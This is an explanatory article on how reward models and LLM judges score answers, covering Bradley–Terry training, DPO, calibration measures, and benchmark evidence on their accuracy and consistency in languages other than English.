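# Reward model reliability and calibration outside English

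## What reward models do and what it means for one to be reliable

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that rates how good the answer is. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores to train the assistant, to choose among several drafts of a reply, and to decide which texts go into the next round of training. The reward model is usually a large language model that developers have trained further to agree with judgments about which of two answers is better. Most of those judgments concern English text, and developers mostly test reward models in English too, but they then apply them in whatever language the assistant's users write. Whether the scores are still reliable in Turkish or Swahili depends a good deal on how developers use them.

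An assistant starts as a language model that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages and books, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it on example answers, and after that on preferences. Researchers call the assistant in this last stage the policy. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

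### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that an annotator marked as chosen and one marked as rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these labels are not ground truth in the way the solution to a mathematics problem is. Annotators work under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and some will reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

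To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a growing lead brings the probability closer to 100%. Training adjusts the reward model to make a loss as small as possible, and for one pair that loss is

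loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The loss is also about four and a half times as steep in the second case, so training pushes much harder to correct a wrongly ordered pair than to widen the gap in a correctly ordered one.

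Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. Lambert makes this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for a constant added to every score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state a stronger version in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A question in Swahili and its English translation are different prompts, so a reward model could score every Swahili answer three points below its English counterpart and still have the same loss as a model that scores the two languages alike, as long as each training pair stays within one language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model should be evaluated by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream, and that its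 raw score should not be read as an absolute amount of quality.

### Scalar models, LLM judges and the implicit reward in DPO

The standard reward model is a language model with a small added linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (word or word fragment) of the answer into a single number. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls these scalar models discriminative and distinguishes them from generative ones, which also write a critique.

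The simplest generative reward model is an LLM judge, a general language model that developers prompt to compare answers or grade them one at a time. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants. It instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, ignore their order and length, explain its assessment, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail trained scalar models on tests built for reward models. The results in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) fit that description only loosely. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, led the table with 84.1 points, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a judge. On the mathematics questions, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and Skywork scored 77.6.

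Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective of ordinary RLHF, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before preference training. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy π gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

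r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the remaining terms can be put into the Bradley–Terry loss to train the policy directly on the pairs. The trained policy can also be used as a reward model, where an answer scores well if training has made it more likely. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become four times as likely scores 0.14 and one that has become half as likely scores −0.07, so the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 55%.

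### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward the answers that scored well. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. One popular algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as sampling a group of answers to each prompt, subtracting the group's mean score from each answer's score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training therefore depends on how each answer scores relative to the others in its group.

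In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. This process does not change any model's weights.

Developers can also use the score to label new preference pairs. They sample two answers, mark the higher-scoring one as chosen, and train another model on the resulting pairs, often with DPO. LLM judges do much of this labeling. One of the two datasets that Malik and colleagues used to train their own reward models contains 270,000 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rejection sampling is similar, but the developer keeps the best-scoring answers as examples for the policy to imitate.

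Finally, a developer can set a fixed threshold and keep only the texts that score above it, whether they are candidate training data or answers about to be shown to a user. The share that passes is the acceptance rate.

### Ranking, level and confidence

A reward model can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. The first is ranking answers correctly, measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score (guessing gives 50%). The second is giving equal content equal scores, so that a good answer and its faithful translation get the same score. The language offset is how much higher or lower a scorer rates the same content because of the language it is written in. The third is calibration, which means that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The four uses depend on these properties to different degrees.

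| Use of the score | Correct ranking | Equal scores for equal content | Confidence that matches accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | Needed | Needed if answers to one prompt mix languages | Matters through the size of the score gaps |
| Best of n | Needed | Needed if answers to one prompt mix languages | Needed only for choosing n or for declining to answer |
| Labelling new pairs | Needed | Needed if a pair mixes languages | Needed only for discarding doubtful pairs |
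| Filtering by a threshold | Needed | Needed | Needed if the threshold is a probability |

A reward model's ranking accuracy predicts its usefulness well in best-of-n sampling but less well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on a range of standard tasks, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. But across 17 reinforcement learning runs, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Reward models that had started from a different base model than the policy often failed to help, even when they scored near the top. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

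The level of the scores matters most when a threshold is applied to them. If three answers score 1.4, 1.1 and 0.6 in English, two pass a threshold of 1.0. If the same answers in another language each score half a point less, none pass, although their order and the pairwise accuracy are unchanged. A threshold on such scores is unreliable even in a single language. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that training on pairs teaches a model which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable, so best-of-n may return the best of several unacceptable answers. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting annotators reject every answer on offer. The option to reject then scores zero by definition, and a score above zero means that annotators would, on average, prefer the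 answer to none. This gives the scale a fixed point, which it lacks when the model is trained on ordinary preference pairs.

*RewardBench 2* includes a small monolingual test similar to the equal-content test. Its "Ties" questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a reward model does well if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right answers. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked first overall but scored 81.2 on this part, while the runner-up scored 90.1. This suggests that a model can rank answers well without scoring equally correct ones evenly.

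Reinforcement learning is largely unaffected by a language offset, a constant difference in how a reward model scores one language relative to another. Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions which differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, and GRPO removes such an offset by subtracting the group mean. If it subtracted the average over a whole mixed-language batch instead, the offset would add noise to individual updates, though it would still cancel in expectation. But if the policy answers the same prompt sometimes in Hindi and sometimes in English, the offset differs between those responses, and training favours whichever language scores higher.

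Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to a change of scale. In the exact solution above, the reward appears only as r/β, so halving all the score gaps in a language has the same effect as doubling the penalty there, and the policy moves less. GRPO mostly cancels this effect by dividing by the standard deviation, but some variants omit the division. Rescaling also changes a reward model's confidence, which under Bradley–Terry is σ of the score gap. Doubling the scores in the worked pair from 2.0 and 0.5 to 4.0 and 1.0 keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence from 82% to 95%.

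Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) explain in *Know What You Don't Know* when calibration matters. They study process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as it is generated, and note that picking the best of n answers requires no calibration, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same answer on top. Calibration does matter for deciding how many answers to sample. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one success with probability C takes about log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts. For C = 95% and p = 0.5, that is five attempts. If the reward model outputs 0.5 but the true probability is 0.2, five attempts have only a 67% chance of including a correct answer, and fourteen are needed. Park and colleagues found such overestimates in strong process reward models, especially on hard problems unlike the training data.

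### Measuring confidence

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as confidence that matches accuracy: of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The paper found that neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but typically overconfident. Its main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

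| Average confidence in the bin | Judgments | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

ECE = 0.20 × 5 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.50 × 15 = 13 points, or 0.13. The model is overconfident in all three bins.

ECE changes with the choice of bins, as Pavlenko and colleagues note, and Park and colleagues add that a useless predictor can score well on it. A model that put 69% confidence on each of these 100 judgments would have an ECE of zero, because 69 are correct, but its confidence would not help identify which ones. Pooling languages can also hide calibration errors. If judgments at 80% confidence are right 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Tamil, with equal numbers of each, the pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

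The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and in expectation the score is lowest when each confidence equals the true probability. If every judgment in the table has exactly its bin's confidence, the score is 0.22. Correcting the confidences to 55%, 60% and 80% would lower it only to 0.20, because the outcomes remain uncertain even when the model is well calibrated.

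*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn correct judgment has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A coin flip would give 0.5. In the table, AUROC is 0.64, counting equal confidences as half a win. Correcting the three confidences leaves it at 0.64 because their order does not change. For this reason, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that AUROC measures ranking and not calibration. A model's AUROC can stay the same from one language to the next even if its confidence becomes badly inflated.

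The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen to best fit a fresh set of labelled examples (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). Dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the scores, so the model's choices and accuracy stay the same and only its confidence changes. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later be used on, but an English calibration set does not meet that condition for Tamil. The method has limits even within one language, and Park and colleagues found it inadequate for process reward models.

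### High-resource and low-resource languages

Languages differ enormously in how much text is available for a model to learn from. English, Mandarin and Spanish are high-resource languages, while Yoruba and Quechua are low-resource ones. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict the amount of text, since Hausa has tens of millions of speakers but only a modest amount of text online. Studies define "low-resource" differently, so a finding about such languages is hard to interpret without knowing which ones the researchers tested. A language can also have plenty of web text but almost no preference pairs.

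Pretraining allows a reward model to work in a language for which it has no preference pairs. When one network learns to predict text in many languages, sentences with the same meaning tend to get similar internal representations, whatever their language. Fine-tuning on English pairs teaches the final linear layer to score quality from those representations, and the same layer can then score a Turkish answer. This is called cross-lingual transfer, with English as the source language and Turkish as the target language. The representations overlap only partly across languages, so a score can depend on an answer's language as well as its content.

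*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) traces the evidence for such transfer back to 2019, first in text classifiers and later in large language models fine-tuned on many tasks at once. Transfer is weaker for languages that are distant from the source language and have little text, but including a small amount of multilingual data in the fine-tuning mix helps.

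## How often reward models pick the better answer in other languages

One way to measure this transfer is to translate an English test for reward models and count how many pairs the models still rank correctly. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, did so for 23 languages. They started from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 English preference pairs, and ran prompts and answers through Google Translate. People then reviewed the translations and removed items with several errors, along with items that only make sense in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". About 2,870 pairs per language remained. (The 23 languages do not include English, and they seem to include Chinese twice, in simplified and traditional characters.)

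### How much accuracy falls

Every model scored lower on the translated pairs than on the English ones. LLM judges lost about 3% on average, and the worst lost 6%. Scalar reward models and DPO-trained models used as implicit reward models both lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst. Models that did well in English still tended to do well in translation (correlation 0.92), so an English leaderboard is a fair guide to which model to pick, but it overstates how accurate that model will be in other languages.

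For the ten models that did best on the translated test, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat, 5.6 on hard chat, 6.0 on safety and 2.3 on reasoning. Seven of the ten were LLM judges, two were scalar models and one was a DPO model. Averaging the judges and the trained reward models separately gives a rather different picture:

| Category | Change for the seven LLM judges | Change for the three trained reward models |
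| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | −1.7 points | −17.1 points |
| Hard chat | −6.1 points | −4.8 points |
| Safety | −4.4 points | −8.9 points |
| Reasoning | −1.6 points | −3.4 points |

Most of the drop in accuracy on ordinary chat comes from the three trained models, two of which fell by more than 20 points. On hard chat, which includes pairs where the worse answer looks attractive but ignores the instruction, the judges dropped slightly more. Three trained models are too few to generalise from. Accuracy fell least on the reasoning pairs, which may be because they consist of mathematics and code, much of which looks the same in any language.

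Some models are also much less even across languages than others.

| Model | Type | Average | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Scalar | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |
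| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Scalar | 66.9% | 56.3% (Hindi) | 75.2% (Portuguese) |

A developer who saw only URM's average would not guess that it gets more than a third of the Hebrew pairs wrong.

Gureja and colleagues report that reward models do better in languages with more data, which they grade from class 0 (the least) to class 5 (the most). The relation is loose in their full results, where the lowest averages across all 23 models are for Persian (64.1%), Hebrew (64.4%), Hindi (64.7%) and Greek (65.0%), even though Persian and Hindi are in class 4. Romanian and Ukrainian are in class 3 but average 68.6% and 68.4%, not far below Portuguese, the highest at 70.5%. (The paper's summary names Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8%, but the full results do not support this.) Gureja and colleagues also find higher scores for languages in Latin and Cyrillic script, which fits the four lowest averages better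 than the amount of data does.

Accuracy can stay the same while the choices change. A model that is right on 80% of pairs in both English and Indonesian may miss the same fifth of the pairs in both languages, or a different fifth in each. To tell these cases apart, Gureja and colleagues compare each model's choices with its own choices in English, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

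Kappa is 1 when a model makes identical choices across languages and 0 when its choices agree no more often than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a model that misses the same pairs in both languages has a kappa of 1, while one that misses entirely different pairs and makes the same choice only 60% of the time has a kappa of 0.2. None of the tested models reached 1, and the more accurate models were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% to 71.8%), but Llama's choices changed less from language to language. Most of the changes were in chat.

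The translated pairs keep their English labels, on the assumption that translation does not change which answer is better. Gureja and colleagues checked this by asking native speakers to choose between the answers in a sample of pairs. At first the speakers agreed with the labels on 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After filtering and corrections, agreement rose to 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%. Most disagreements came from annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with them and settled the labels according to the purpose of the safety questions. This is reasonable for a safety test, but it makes the later figures a poor measure of what Hindi or Spanish speakers would choose without guidance.

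The benchmark also has 800 pairs that do not come from RewardBench. Each pair has two translations of the same text, between English and either German or Chinese, and human translators had rated both. When the ratings were far apart, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better translation 87% to 97% of the time, depending on the direction. When the ratings were close, its accuracy ranged from 62.5% (German to English) to 84% (English to Chinese).

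### Scores since 2024

Newer models do considerably better on the same benchmark. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports results for one reward model and two judges, and the table compares them with GPT-4 Turbo, the leader in 2024. The six European languages are Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

| Model | Type | Six European languages | All 23 languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
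| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | LLM judge | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | LLM judge | 80.2% | 78.9% |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on English preference data, now beats the best judge of 2024 by almost five points. Its accuracy still varies more across languages than the leading judge's. Its average over the other 17 languages is about 87.3%, 3.4 points below its European average, while the Qwen judge loses only about 0.6 points. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott give no English scores for these models, so it is unclear how much of the gap to English remains. RewardBench has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of its questions in training.

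### Pairs collected separately in each language

Machine translation can ruin a test item. In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) describe a line of Python that came back with Korean words in the code and no longer made sense as a program. Their own benchmark has 4,981 pairs collected separately in 18 languages, including Basque, Galician, Swahili and Telugu. Some of the material is still translated, but most pairs have no exact counterpart in other languages.

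| Part | Languages | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 11 | 1,970 | A worked solution that reaches the right result | One that reaches a wrong result |
| Chat | 7 | 444 | The reply that people ranked higher | The reply that people ranked lower |
| Linguistics | 6 | 450 | A correct rhyme, homophone or alphabetical order | An incorrect one |
| Language hallucination | 7 | 1,203 | An answer that a native speaker checked | The same answer with words from other languages mixed in |
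| Safety | 10 | 914 | A refusal of a harmful request | A harmful answer |

Twelve models picked the better answer 68.9% of the time on average. The best was a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, with 82.1%, ahead of GPT-4 with 74.6%. GPT-4 did better on reasoning, chat and linguistics, but Skywork led overall, mainly because of its safety score. GPT-4 preferred the refusal in only 42.6% of the safety pairs, and one scalar model did so in 14.4%. Son and colleagues suspect that the adversarial wording of the requests caused these low scores. Poor language in the refusals cannot explain them, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language, and they were more fluent than the harmful answers, which came from Google Translate.

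Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4% lower on safety. The linguistics figure rests on very little evidence, since the only low-resource language in that part is Galician, with 75 pairs. The safety figure covers Basque, Galician and Swahili, with 275 pairs in total. On reasoning, models did better in the low-resource languages, Swahili and Telugu. Son and colleagues attribute this to the language model that wrote the solutions. Its wrong solutions were persuasive in high-resource languages but often plainly wrong in low-resource ones, which made the better answer easier to spot. Because the pairs were collected separately, a difference between two languages may come from the pairs and not from the reward model being tested. One part of the benchmark is strictly parallel, with 50 easy pairs in each of 122 languages. There, the gap between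 the scores of good and bad answers tends to be smaller in languages with fewer resources.

### Kazakh, Bengali and questions about images

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) again uses translation, but with a stronger translator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and questions about images. Its benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, has more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages: English and the languages of M-RewardBench, plus Bengali and Kazakh. Half of the pairs come from VL-RewardBench, an English test of judges that can read images. The table gives accuracy on that half for some of the study's 22 models.

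| Judge | English | Bengali | Kazakh | Average of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.6% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.6% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9% | 59.8% | 58.5% | 62.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0% | 57.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% |

Language hardly affects the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest judge, which scores about one point lower in Kazakh than in English. InternVL drops almost nine points, to near chance. Most models scored lowest in Kazakh.

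Laskar and colleagues also write that cheaper versions of strong models often fail badly in other languages despite doing well in English. Their results do not support this for the most striking case, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which did about as badly in English (40.2%) as it did on average over all languages (40.8%). A score below 50% can partly reflect formatting, because the researchers counted any verdict their program could not parse as wrong.

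The other half of the benchmark consists of questions about charts. Humans did not label the full set, and Laskar and colleagues instead measured accuracy as agreement with GPT-5's choices. In a sample of 300 pairs, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time. Here too, ten of the fifteen open models did worst in Kazakh.

Laskar and colleagues then repeated part of the test with weaker translations. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68.8% on translations by Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% on those by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 58.1% on those by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. That drop of more than ten points is larger than the gap between English and Kazakh for any judge in the table. The ranking of the models did not change, so a poorly translated benchmark may still be useful for ranking judges, but not for measuring how accurate they are on text that people wrote in the language. The effect was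 smaller in M-RewardBench, where accuracy fell by one to three points when Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, an open translation model.

### Whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language

A reliable judge should give the same verdict on the same answer whatever language it is in. Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using five datasets that each contain the same items in several languages and together cover 25 languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, school mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. The judges saw one answer at a time and either marked it correct or incorrect or graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. They report an average kappa of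 about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for the correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for the grades.

These kappa values make the judges look less consistent across languages than they were. Wrong answers that match across languages are hard to obtain, so Fu and Liu used only reference answers, and a perfect judge would have marked every one correct. When almost all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a few differing verdicts can push kappa toward zero. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reading comprehension answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Chance agreement was 0.977² + 0.023², or about 95.5%, so a kappa of 0.14 means that two languages received the same verdict about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries. It accepted 65.6% of them, and by the same calculation two languages received the same verdict only about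 79% of the time.

Some of the inconsistency between languages is real. Llama 3.3 accepted 79% of the reading comprehension answers, and its verdicts in two languages matched on only about 69% of items. On mathematics, Cohen's kappa between its Telugu and English verdicts was 0.002. It accepted about 64% of the mathematics answers overall, so a high acceptance rate is less likely to explain this low kappa. For Spanish and German, the judges' kappas with English on reading comprehension were between 0.30 and 0.61. Because the test contains no wrong answers, it does not show whether judges accept more errors in some languages than in others.

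Fu and Liu found that neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably made verdicts more consistent. Asking for an explanation along with the grade helped a little, raising GPT-4o's kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32. They also recommend a majority vote among three open models. On reading comprehension, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the weakest model and 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 alone. Voting therefore mainly protects developers who do not know which judge is weak.

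### Local knowledge and values

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for abilities that translated English questions cannot test, such as understanding a Thai idiom or knowing Korean customs. It has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each in its own language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, and draw on sources such as the World Values Survey and collections of idioms. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The researchers produced the right answers by giving a strong language model reference material on the culture in question, and the wrong answers by giving models deliberately mismatched material. Three annotators per culture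 checked 200 questions and agreed more than 80% of the time.

The LLM judge Qwen3-235B-A22B scored highest, at 76.5%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. The best scalar model scored 73.0%, and seven of the top ten models were LLM judges. Models did well on safety and worst on values. Scores were not clearly higher in English. The leading judge scored 71.5% in English and 83.4% in German, but each culture has its own questions, so the gap does not mean that the judge knows German culture better.

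High accuracy on translated pairs turns out to be a weak guide to cultural knowledge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a number of models on both CARB and M-RewardBench in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Four of them scored about 80% on M-RewardBench but were far apart on CARB:

| Model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 80.4% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 79.9% | 59.9% |
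| RRM-7B | 79.9% | 40.9% |

They also trained the same policy with 17 reward models and tested the results on cultural tasks. The reward models' M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10% of the differences between the trained policies, which was not statistically significant, while their CARB scores explained more than 60%. CARB has an advantage here because its questions resemble the final tasks, and GPT-4o did some of the grading. M-RewardBench may still predict quality on other tasks, though Malik and colleagues found that even in English, benchmark accuracy only weakly predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning.

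In a smaller experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited answers to 100 questions each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of CARB. One edit replaced the central cultural concept, which should change the score substantially. The others, which should change it little, removed the name of the culture, rephrased the text or changed its language. The best reward models' scores roughly followed this pattern. The weaker models' scores changed more after the superficial edits than after the change of concept, which suggests that some of their correct choices on CARB depend little on knowledge of the culture.

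Even this benchmark depends partly on English. Its questions on everyday knowledge and values came from English-language sources. GPT-4o translated them into the local languages, and human annotators then corrected them. The benchmark is therefore unlikely to include questions that only someone living in the culture would think to ask.

### Which languages the tests cover

Together these tests cover several dozen languages, but few for which little text exists.

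| Test | Languages besides English | Origin of the items | Languages its authors call low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-RewardBench | 23 | Translated from English | None |
| MM-Eval, main parts | 17 | Mostly collected in each language | Basque, Galician, Swahili, Telugu |
| MM-JudgeBench | 24 | Translated from English | Kazakh |
| CARB | 9 | Cultural sources, partly translated from English | None named |
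| Fu and Liu | 24 | Existing parallel datasets | Arabic and Telugu, among others |

The last column depends heavily on how each study defines resource levels. Arabic is high-resource in M-RewardBench, medium-resource in MM-Eval and low-resource in Fu and Liu. Outside the easy 122-language part of MM-Eval, Swahili is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa in these tests.

Research using LLM judges has similar gaps. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of 650 papers that mention LLM judges, only 33 use them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Nineteen of the 33 include at least one low-resource language, or 13 under a stricter definition that excludes languages such as Indonesian and Thai. The only sub-Saharan languages included are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and no paper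 includes an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

In 23 of the 33 papers, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct labels in at least one language. Sometimes that language was only English. One study built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers report no such comparison, and three of these use judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Ten papers use only GPT models as judges, so an error specific to those models would go unnoticed.

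Where researchers have compared judges with people, agreement depends on the language. The review cites Watts and colleagues (2024), who found that judges agreed less with human raters when scoring answers one at a time, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and when answers involved culturally specific details. In English, strong judges have matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. M-RewardBench, MM-JudgeBench and CARB don't include Odia or any other language with so little text, so high scores on these benchmarks cannot replace a check against Odia speakers.

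## Using a reward model trained in one language to judge another

In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues used the English-trained Skywork model to score answers in several European languages. Good benchmark accuracy alone doesn't justify this, because a developer also needs to know whether a policy trained with an English reward model gets better in Turkish, and whether a Turkish reward model would have improved it more.

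Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, studied both questions with this procedure:

1. Fine-tune a multilingual language model on example answers in the target language. The result is the starting policy.
2. Train a reward model on human judgments of answers in the source language.
3. Have the starting policy write answers in the target language, and score them with the source-language reward model as it is, with no translation or further training.
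4. Optimize the policy on those scores, either with best-of-64 sampling or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO.
5. Show a judge one answer from the optimized policy and one from the starting policy. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the optimized policy wins, so 50% means no improvement.

The method assumes that a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish. Wu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for most tasks but expect the reward model to transfer less well where quality depends on culture.

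### Summaries and conversations in 2024

The first task was summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For each language, the reward model was trained on roughly 8,000 to 14,000 summaries that people had rated as good or bad. The second task was dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, and it used ordinary preference pairs. The models were small by current standards (the summarization model had 3.7 billion parameters). Human evaluators judged the English and Spanish outputs. In the table, a foreign reward model is one trained in a language other than the policy's.

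| Task and method | Policy's language | Win rate, own-language reward model | Win rates, foreign reward models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, best of 64 | English | 60.9% | 51.9% (Russian) to 62.6% (Spanish), average 57.9% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | Spanish | 69.0% | 61.2% (Vietnamese) to 67.4% (English), average 64.5% |
| Summaries, PPO | English | 61.4% | 58.7% (Spanish) to 66.2% (Vietnamese), average 62.9% |
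| Summaries, PPO | Spanish | 62.7% | 60.6% (Russian) to 65.9% (English), average 64.1% |
| Dialogue, best of 64 | English | 67.6% | 71.4% (Spanish) |
| Dialogue, best of 64 | Spanish | 56.4% | 52.0% (English) |

Only one combination reached the human win rates above 70% that Wu and colleagues advertise, a Spanish reward model choosing English dialogue replies. An English reward model choosing Spanish replies had a win rate of 52.0%. The evaluators judged 100 examples per combination for best-of-64 and 250 for PPO, which gives margins of error of roughly ten and six points, so 52.0% is indistinguishable from no improvement. Still, all 22 combinations that used a reward model trained in another language had win rates above 50%, which would be very unlikely if the scores did not transfer between languages at all.

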